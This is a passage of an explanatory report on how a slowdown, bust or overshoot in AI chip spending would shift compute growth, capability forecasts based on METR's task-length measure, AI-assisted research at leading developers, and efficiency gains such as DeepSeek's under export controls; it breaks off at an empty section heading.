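# How an AI spending slowdown or overshoot would change AI safety and governance strategy

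## What would count as a slowdown, a bust or an overshoot in AI spending?

Compute, the computing power that companies use to train, study and run AI models, comes from expensive chips in data centres. Chang (2026) reported in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together expect to spend more than $720 billion in 2026, mostly to build this infrastructure. That is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier.

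People who work on AI safety (keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm) and on AI governance (the laws, standards and agreements that apply to those systems) often plan around projections of AI spending. Other guesses depend on these projections, such as when models will reach some worrying capability, how many companies will be able to afford to build them, and how many chips a regulator would have to track. If spending departs from the projected path, people will need to revisit all of those guesses, and the changes won't necessarily all favour safety.

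### From money to chips to capability

Most AI spending is capital expenditure, meaning money spent on lasting assets, mainly chips, data centres and power equipment. The biggest spenders are hyperscalers, cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that build data centres at global scale. Smaller companies called neoclouds, which often borrow heavily, also buy AI chips and rent them out. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from both.

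Only part of capital expenditure goes to chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, put about 65% of its technical investment into servers and networking equipment and the rest into data centres, according to its remarks to investors, quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon's total also includes a lot of spending that has little to do with AI, since only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent that quarter went to its cloud division.

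AI spending takes time to become usable compute because chips need electricity, cooling and a network before they can run. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, reports that this takes companies months, and that the chief executive of Vertiv, an equipment supplier to data centres, names power, permits and skilled labour as the limits. Some of one year's spending therefore becomes usable compute only in the next.

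Engineers count compute in chips or in operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Newer chips generally do more operations per dollar, so a company with a fixed budget can usually buy more compute each year. Budgets have also been rising, so compute has grown very fast. *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026) cites an estimate by the non-profit research firm Epoch AI that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

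Developers divide their compute among three uses:

- Training is the long computation that produces a model.
- Experiments are the runs, mostly smaller, in which researchers try out methods before committing to a large training run, or study models that they already have. Much of the safety research that needs compute belongs here.
- Serving customers, which engineers call inference, means running the finished model every time someone asks it a question or gives it a task.

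Serving brings in revenue from customers, but it can be expensive. Meta told investors that its personal agent, Muse, takes a lot of compute to run, and that it expects to improve Muse's cost efficiency more than tenfold within a year. Because all three uses draw on the same chips, a developer with less compute than it expected can choose what to cut. It might protect its biggest training run and cut back on experiments, or it might limit customers' use. A 20% change in total compute can therefore change any one use by much more or less than 20%.

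The link from compute to capability (what a model can do) is even looser. Models trained with more compute tend to perform better, but developers also improve algorithmic efficiency, which lets them reach the same capability with less compute.

### Shortfall, bust, overshoot and pacing

A shortfall is spending that grows more slowly than projected, or stops growing, without a collapse. A forecast by the bank UBS would be an example. In July, UBS estimated that hyperscalers' capital expenditure would rise 76% in 2026, to $673 billion, then 25% in 2027 and only 6% in 2028 (Masoni, 2026, *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*). Spending would still rise each year, to about $841 billion in 2027 and $892 billion in 2028, but it would be far below a projection that assumed another few years of 70% growth.

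A bust is a sharp fall in spending and asset prices after companies have built more capacity than revenue can pay for. In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, described a scenario in which returns disappoint, financing suddenly dries up, and the investment boom turns into a "protracted bust". Companies that need new loans to finish their data centres would be the first in trouble.

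An overshoot is spending that exceeds projections. People easily confuse it with overbuilding, which is spending more than revenue can pay for. A company could spend twice what analysts projected and earn it all back, or spend exactly what they projected and fail because it had too few customers. An overshoot in one year can also lead to overbuilding and then a bust a few years later, so a planner may have to deal with both an overshoot and a bust.

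The same level of spending can be an overshoot or a slowdown, depending on the baseline. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably spend a trillion dollars together in 2027. That would be an overshoot of almost a fifth relative to the total implied by UBS's July forecast. But the same four companies have nearly tripled their spending in two years, or about 1.7-fold a year, and another year at that rate would take them from roughly $730 billion to about $1.24 trillion. Against that trend, a trillion dollars is a shortfall of about a fifth. A plan for a spending slowdown needs to state which projection it uses as the baseline.

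Pacing differs from all of these because it means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. It might not reduce spending at all. Developers could agree to hold back their largest training runs but keep buying chips, which could create a compute overhang, a stock of available chips large enough that capabilities could jump quickly once someone decides to use them. A deliberate halt is not pacing if it is made for other reasons. In July 2026 New York became the first US state to stop construction of large new data centres, for one year, because of concerns about power costs, water supplies and the burden on local communities. Enough measures of that kind could cause a shortfall.

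### Where spending stands in late 2026

Amazon, Google and Meta all raised their spending plans for 2026 between January and July. In October Amazon and Google left theirs unchanged, Meta lifted the bottom of its range and Microsoft made a small cut. Fitzgerald collected the guidance that these four companies, the largest US spenders, gave to investors:

| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
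| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Google | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

Figures of nearly $750 billion date from July, when *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) reported expected spending of $745 billion for the year. The October range is slightly lower. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, which it attributed to late deliveries of capacity by outside suppliers. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

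Spending in 2026 is a modest overshoot relative to the January plans. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and over $515 billion in the first nine months. They would meet their full-year guidance if they spent about as much in the fourth quarter as in the third. They have not yet given totals for 2027, only phrases such as "increase significantly" and "meaningfully more".

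The strain is easier to see in their free cash flow, the money a company has left after running its business and paying for capital expenditure. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion over the twelve months to September, down 70% from a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

Alphabet's case drew the most attention. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) describes its third-quarter results, published on October 28. The business generated $42.3 billion in cash, but Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, more than twice as much as a year earlier. It raised more than enough to cover the gap by issuing $28.7 billion of new notes and selling $12.4 billion of new shares. On October 29, its share price fell almost 13%, wiping out $500 billion of market value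 in the worst trading day in the company's history (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

Whether revenue met expectations explains investors' reactions to Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft at least as well as alarm about AI spending does. Alphabet missed expectations for both revenue and earnings, and its search business grew 12% where analysts expected 15%. Amazon also missed on both, and its shares fell about 7% the same week. Microsoft beat expectations, and its shares rose about 4% even though it had just reported $45.2 billion of capital expenditure for the quarter. Investors may be losing patience with heavy spending at companies whose older businesses are weakening.

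Some forecasters have lowered their numbers for the rest of the decade. On November 11, Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower told CNBC that spending on data centres up to 2030 might come to $3–4 trillion rather than the $7 trillion her side had projected. One investor's remark on television is weak evidence by itself, but it points in the same direction as the UBS forecast.

Companies that rent out compute, by contrast, report strong demand. CoreWeave, a large cloud provider specializing in AI, said in November that it was "largely sold out through 2027", and Thoelcke reports that prices for two older generations of Nvidia chips, Ampere and Hopper, rose 30% to 50% in a single quarter. Oracle had 97.9% of its AI chips in use and renewed expiring contracts at a 20% premium.

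Spending forecasts can fall even while chips are sold out. Companies spend less than projected if power connections and permits hold back construction, or if customers lose interest. Rental prices for compute help distinguish the two, because they rise when supply is short and fall when demand weakens and chips stand idle, which could be the start of a bust. In late 2026, rental prices indicate scarcity. However, the statements about demand come from sellers, CoreWeave was still making a loss, and customers with contracts for 2028 may be unable to pay when the time comes.

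The Bank of England raised a worry similar to that last one on November 26. Its Financial Policy Committee called the financing of AI investment "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), and said that stress in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a developer that then spends the money on the same maker's chips. The opacity comes largely from arrangements outside companies' own balance sheets. Meta, for instance, has a 20% share in data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald, who follows these accounts closely, was not sure whether Meta's share would appear in its reported capital expenditure.

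According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects hyperscalers' AI-related bond issues to more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, around 8% of all bonds issued by companies with investment-grade credit ratings. It also estimates that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion. The second figure measures exposure rather than losses, and includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as ordinary debt. It covers six companies, the four above plus Oracle and SpaceX, according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026). Bond buyers had become choosier by the summer. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, noted that demand had fallen from nearly five times the bonds on offer in February to less than twice in July.

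Then, in one week in November, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, though prices partly recovered afterwards. This was not a bust under the definition above, because the hyperscalers had not cut their spending and the Bank saw only limited effects on other markets. But the Bank warned that the $4 trillion of commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, and a fall in its share price doesn't let a company cancel a signed lease.

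### Why less spending need not mean less compute

Spending is a yearly flow, while installed compute, the total capacity of all the chips in place, builds up over years, so the two can move quite differently. The growth rates in the following example are round numbers chosen to show the arithmetic, not a forecast.

Suppose spending on chips has grown 1.7-fold a year for a long time, the compute a dollar buys has grown 1.4-fold a year, and nobody retires chips.

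1. The compute bought each year has then grown 1.7 × 1.4 = 2.38-fold a year. Call this year's purchases 1 unit. Last year's were 1 ÷ 2.38 = 0.42 units, the year before's 0.18, and so on back.
2. Installed compute at the end of this year is the sum of all these purchases: 1 + 0.42 + 0.18 + 0.07 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 1/2.38), or about 1.725 units.
3. If spending stays flat next year, the same money buys 1.4 units, because compute per dollar has improved. Installed compute grows by 1.4 ÷ 1.725, or about 81%.
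4. If spending halves, the money buys 0.7 units, and installed compute grows by 0.7 ÷ 1.725, or about 41%.

Installed compute would have grown 138% if spending had stayed on trend. It grows much more slowly if spending stays flat or halves, but the world still ends the year with far more compute than it had at the start, even after a halving that newspapers would surely call a crash. With flat spending, the world adds more compute than it did the year before.

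Growth in installed compute slows as the effect of the earlier boom wears off. If spending stays flat for a second year, installed compute grows about 63% that year. With further flat years, the growth rate falls towards 40%, the yearly improvement in compute per dollar.

In practice, owners retire chips, so the yearly growth of installed compute is new purchases minus retirements, divided by the stock at the start of the year. Alphabet told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years. The table applies that figure to the example, along with a more pessimistic figure of three years.

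| Spending next year | Compute bought | Growth, no retirement | Growth, six-year life | Growth, three-year life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grows 1.7-fold | 2.38 units | 138% | 138% | 138% |
| Stays flat | 1.40 units | 81% | 81% | 77% |
| Halves | 0.70 units | 41% | 40% | 33% |

Retiring old chips makes little difference in the first year because companies bought much less compute when those chips were new. If chips last six years, only 0.013 units will be retired next year. Even if they last three years, spending would have to fall by about 87% before installed compute shrank.

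The larger effect comes later, when the chips bought at the peak of the boom wear out. If chips again last three years, and spending halves and stays at that level, installed compute grows 33% in the first year and 26% in the second. Growth drops to about 14% in the third year, when owners retire all the chips they bought at the peak, and then recovers to 40%.

The result also depends on the assumed growth rates. The example's 1.7-fold spending growth is close to the four large companies' rate since 2024, but Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3-fold growth in total capacity is well above the example's 2.38. If purchases had grown 3.3-fold a year, recent chips would make up more of the stock, and a year of flat spending would raise installed compute by 98% instead of 81%, assuming no chips are retired. The 1.4-fold gain per dollar is less certain when chips are scarce, because sellers can raise prices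 and keep part of the improvement. A developer that rents its compute could even get less from a flat budget than it did the year before.

A six-year life is also an accounting estimate, and owners decide when to switch a chip off. They now have good reason to keep old chips running. CoreWeave's chief executive expects to earn more in 2027 from Nvidia chips he bought four years ago than in any previous year, according to the television host Jim Cramer, whom Thoelcke quotes. But a bust could leave some owners with no buyer for their chips and too little rental income to cover the electricity bill. They would then shut down chips that still work, and usable compute could fall faster than any schedule based on age would suggest.

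## How far would slower or faster spending shift AI progress?

If spending on AI chips levelled off, compute would keep growing for years, but more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) concluded in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that AI progress would slow in proportion, so halving the growth rate of research compute would halve the rate of progress. Evidence from 2026 suggests a looser link between compute and progress, because AI systems now do some of the research. But those systems also run on chips, so a lasting shortfall would probably still slow progress a good deal.

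### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

A forecast like this needs a single number for capability. The three researchers used the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself might need only ten minutes. The 80% horizon is stricter, so it is shorter for the same model.

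Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. Compute also grew exponentially over those years, but so did other things, such as the number of people working at the leading developers. A forecast therefore needs an explanation of why more compute would lengthen the horizon.

### From compute to longer tasks

In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the task length Y that an AI system can manage depends on its training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

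Y = F(A × C)

Doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling the size of the training run. F can be almost any smooth function.

The next equation describes how efficiency improves. It comes from the economist Charles Jones's work on growth, in which research turns some input into ideas and ideas may get harder to find over time. Here the input is E, the compute that a developer spends on experiments:

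dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which efficiency rises. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If efficiency grows too slowly to keep up with experimental compute, this ratio rises and efficiency speeds up. If efficiency grows too fast, the ratio falls and it slows down. The growth rate settles where the two effects balance:

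growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

With compute growing as fast as it has been, half of this adjustment takes only months.

Now suppose that a 1% increase in A × C always raises task length by the same percentage, γ, and that training and experimental compute both grow in line with total research compute. Then:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Everything before the last term is constant, so the growth rate of task length is proportional to that of research compute. The researchers infer that γ is constant because task length and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which could not have happened under this model if γ had been changing. They estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Together these give a constant of about 0.89, so task length grows almost as fast as research compute.

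### Halving the growth rate, or raising it

Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving a fourfold annual rate means compute doubles once a year instead of twice. The doubling time for task length then goes from seven months to fourteen.

The table takes fourfold growth as the trend and applies the same relation to slower and faster growth. The last column shows the time needed for tasks to become 64 times as long. That is six doublings, or an increase from roughly two and a half hours to a month of working time.

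| Research compute grows each year | Task length doubles every | Time until tasks are 64 times as long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold (half the trend rate) | 14 months | 7 years |
| 2.8-fold (three quarters) | 9.3 months | 4 years 8 months |
| 4-fold (trend) | 7 months | 3 years 6 months |
| 8-fold (one and a half times) | 4.7 months | 2 years 4 months |
| 16-fold (twice) | 3.5 months | 1 year 9 months |

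A slowdown can shift dates by more than an overshoot of the same proportion. Halving the growth rate delays the milestone by 42 months, while doubling it, which would require 16-fold growth every year, brings the milestone forward by only 21 months.

One unusual year matters much less than a lasting change in growth. If a developer gets 20% more research compute than the trend and then returns to normal growth, it stays about seven weeks ahead, the time compute takes to grow 20% when it quadruples each year. A one-off shortfall of 20% puts it about eight weeks behind. By this estimate, the gap between Fitzgerald's and UBS's forecasts for 2027 would by itself move milestones by less than two months.

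A long plateau in spending would have a larger effect. Suppose task length doubles every seven months at the 138% trend growth in the earlier example. The doubling time would rise to about ten months in the first year of flat spending, when growth is 81%, and to about eighteen months once growth settles at 40%. This calculation ignores the delay between buying chips and releasing models, so the effect would arrive later than it implies.

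Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have been growing their compute faster than the world total, which they can do because they still use only part of it. For now, they might sustain that growth through a modest spending shortfall by taking a larger share. Once they use most of the world's AI compute, they can grow only as fast as chip production does. Maintaining their present growth rate could then require an overshoot in total spending. Epoch AI points out that AI capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding up the build-out from there would take dramatic economic changes.

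### Testing the model on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this chain, the claim that γ is constant. If it is, models that share the same methods but differ in compute should fall on a straight line when task length and training compute are both plotted on logarithmic scales. The slope should also be the same for any set of methods. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 suit this test because each comes in several sizes trained in nearly the same way. The researchers ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise estimated task length from scores on other benchmarks.

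The fit used 30 data points and allowed each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. A single slope then explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text, so the ratio of text to model size varied, and some of the compute was used less efficiently than it could have been. Counting only the compute that a well-balanced run would have needed for the same result raised R² to 0.949.

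That is decent support for the step from training compute to task length across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, though it comes from only two families. It isn't evidence that experimental compute drives algorithmic efficiency, because the methods within each family stay fixed. That half of the model relies on a standard economic assumption and on efficiency estimates that Epoch AI warns could change by nearly a factor of ten under different statistical assumptions.

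Some flattening also remained after the adjustment. A curve that bends downwards fits the data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. On that curve, each further step in capability needs more compute than the last, so a slowdown delays progress more. In the forecast described below, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. An overshoot would also speed up progress less than the table suggests.

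### What OpenAI's own projection implied

To get dates, the researchers used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate and that growth after 2030 would continue at its 2029–2030 pace. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly, which this report classes as a shortfall rather than a bust.

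AI systems that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The delays differ so much because of when the slowdown begins. A model reaches a given task length at 50% reliability well before it reaches the same length at 80%, so more of the progress towards the 50% milestone happens while compute is still growing fast. Most of the wait for the 80% milestone comes after that growth slows. A slowdown that starts in 2028 hardly affects what developers can build in 2027, but it can delay more distant milestones by many years. Anyone planning around a particular capability would need to know whether it would arrive before or after the slowdown begins.

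### Progress has sped up since 2024

The model depends on past growth having been steady, and that growth now looks less steady. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

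If compute growth did not speed up as much as growth in task length, the constant linking the two must have changed. New methods can apparently change that constant, so a future slowdown might start from a different one. Part of the gain may also be temporary. Developers could shift compute into reinforcement learning very quickly while its share of the total was small, but they can't keep doing so once that share is large.

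The forecast dates now look too late. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at about 12 hours. Reaching a working month, about 170 hours, would take 3.8 more doublings. At fourteen months per doubling, models would get there in mid-2030, three years before the slowdown forecast. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of METR's tasks. But even starting from 5.3 hours, models would reach month-long tasks around the end of 2031.

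METR's plot had come to show AI time horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If compute growth halved and the proportional relation still held, the doubling time would rise to eight months, and month-long tasks would arrive in the second half of 2028. The proportional relation may therefore still hold even though the projected dates do not.

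In November 2026 METR updated the measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), found that models kept improving exponentially on some tasks, mainly those that a computer can check, but did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

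Task length on a benchmark can also be a poor guide to what a model does at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If he is right, "month-long tasks in 2028" would describe tidy, checkable problems, and month-long tasks in ordinary research would come later.

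### When AI systems do the research

A more serious objection is that the model leaves out researchers. Its second equation makes experimental compute the only input to better algorithms. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to their model. Using estimates for OpenAI, they gave labour a weight of 0.67 and experimental compute a weight of 0.33 in producing better algorithms, and assumed that staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cut the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff numbers grow slowly. AI systems that do research could make effective labour grow much faster. With the same weights, and compute growing fourfold a year before the halving,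 research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to cancel out the halving. If labour grew fourfold a year, progress would be only about 15% slower than before the halving.

Growth that fast now seems possible. After eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, researchers concluded in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

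The twofold figure is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Some of the difference comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could still make a case that progress jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

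For AI to double the pace of overall progress, it would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Training compute contributes part of overall progress and hasn't sped up, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour would have to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guesses that the necessary figure is now about tenfold. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, describes even a fourfold speed-up as equivalent to every technical employee working four hours for each hour that passes, including in meetings.

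Direct evidence of speed-ups on that scale comes mostly from researchers' own impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, whose median answer was that AI raised output about fourfold. Cotra cites more recent informal reports of about twelvefold. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain. Kwa (2026) inferred from the same figure that researchers sped up more than twofold, assuming the code was as good as before.

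METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomized pilot that does not rely on impressions. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot used a single narrow task with a clear target, the kind of task AI systems do best.

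### Automated researchers need chips too

AI assistance may have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, but that doesn't mean they could have kept up the pace on a fixed supply of compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test will buy more compute to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, but Tadepalli points out that experiments also use compute, and they may use most of it. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training accounts for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute.

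Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes labour four times as productive and the company also quadruples its research compute, software progress is four times as fast. With research compute unchanged, it is only 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. Dividing METR's 80% in the same 55:45 ratio attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to the extra compute. This split holds only if Anthropic could add compute at a roughly constant price. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the argument, gives an estimate that the full 80% would be attributable to AI if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

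Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from what a sensible company would do, so his split is an estimate. Anthropic's staff give it some support. One researcher told METR that ideas and compute now limit the work, and code no longer does. METR expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli attributes to Anthropic's ability to buy more. A spending slowdown could take that ability away.

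Automated research already uses a lot of compute at OpenAI. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days, and the heaviest users used up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but the agents still take chips away from experiments and paying customers.

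Full automation could therefore tie progress to compute again. Suppose AI systems did all the research labour. The amount of labour would then depend on how many chips ran them and how efficiently, so it would grow as fast as compute and algorithmic efficiency combined. With g as the growth rate of compute and the same weights as before:

growth of A = 0.95 × [0.33 × g + 0.67 × (g + growth of A)]

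This works out to 2.6 × g, compared with 0.95 × g in the original model. Task length would grow about 1.85 times as fast as the original equation implies, but still in proportion to compute. Halving compute growth would halve the rate of progress, though from a higher starting rate. An overshoot would speed up progress in the same proportion by paying for more automated researchers and experiments.

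Progress could keep accelerating without new chips only if λ/β times 0.67 were greater than one, which requires a λ/β above about 1.5. The estimated λ/β is 0.95, which gives a product of 0.64. But this is a rough estimate for a single company from before AI systems did much of its research, so it doesn't rule out a value above 1.5. If the true value is that high, a spending slowdown after full automation would do little to slow progress.

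## Does scarce computing power make AI research more efficient?

How much a spending shortfall slows AI progress depends partly on how it affects algorithmic efficiency. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, developers find better methods by running experiments, so slower growth in compute also slows gains in efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise lists experimental compute among the possible bottlenecks on better algorithms. This view has some support from people who train large models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. A developer that can't afford large-scale tests therefore has no way to tell which of these innovations work.

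Efficiency might instead improve faster when chips are scarce than when they are plentiful. John Hicks argued in 1932 that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it, which economists now call induced innovation. By this reasoning, a developer short of chips would put more of its researchers to work on saving compute.

But induced innovation is mainly a claim about what researchers work on. They could work only on saving compute and still make slower progress because they lack the chips to test their ideas. So evidence that developers economize when chips are scarce doesn't show that efficiency improves faster.

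### DeepSeek under export controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, a chip that complied with the rules at the time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, relied on H800s for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, compared V3 with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train. Llama took 30.84 million, on the superior H100, and performed no better. That is an elevenfold saving, to which three methods contributed:

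- In a mixture of experts, the model consists of many sub-networks and runs only a few of them on each piece of text, so each piece takes less arithmetic.
- Mixed-precision training does much of the arithmetic with shorter, less exact numbers, which chips process faster.
- Multi-head latent attention compresses what the model has to hold in memory about the text so far, which helps most when the model is serving users.

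The 2.788 million hours cover only the final training of V3. DeepSeek's technical report priced them at $2 each, or about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial experiments. Nobody outside the company knows how much those would add. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. That ratio would bring DeepSeek's total to 3.7 million hours. If training took a tenth of all research compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume for OpenAI in one calculation, the total would be about 28 million. Llama's figure also leaves out Meta's experiments, so the elevenfold comparison still holds for the final runs.

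It is much less clear that scarcity caused the saving. Llama 3.1 is an easy model to beat on this measure because it runs its whole network on every piece of text. Google, which had no shortage of chips, had already built a mixture-of-experts model that trained about seven times as fast as a comparable conventional one. Barnett (2025) traced 17 of the innovations in V3 in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* and found that DeepSeek had developed five. That share may be too high, since developers tend to cite their own work. Scarcity may have made DeepSeek more eager to combine and refine these methods, but other organizations had invented most of them.

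Chinese companies also worked around the shortage by stockpiling chips and using cloud services, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The paper also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. That fits induced innovation, but the study covers chip companies, and their higher research spending doesn't mean that AI developers found better methods faster. DeepSeek had become very efficient and still wanted more chips. Its chief executive said the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips.

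### Cheaper training, cheaper use and distillation

Developers can often save on training by spending more on inference, or the reverse. Patel and Han (2026) point out in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that leading developers train their models on up to 100 times as much text as they would if they only wanted to save on training. Compared with an equally capable larger model, a smaller one trained on more text costs more to train but less to run. Reasoning models shift spending from training to inference. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, though each answer cost substantially more. In a compute shortfall, a developer with many customers would probably try hardest to save on inference, while one with few customers could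 accept expensive answers in return for a cheaper training run.

Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, can save far more. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, using 3% as much training compute. But BERT had to be trained first, so the first DistilBERT took 103% of BERT's training compute in total, and only developers who came later saved any.

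Distillation may partly explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months. It doesn't give a developer capabilities that the larger model lacks. If a bust ended the largest training runs, followers could keep distilling the existing models and narrow the gap for a while. After that they would have no better models to learn from, and distillation would stop making their research more efficient.

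### How fast efficiency has improved

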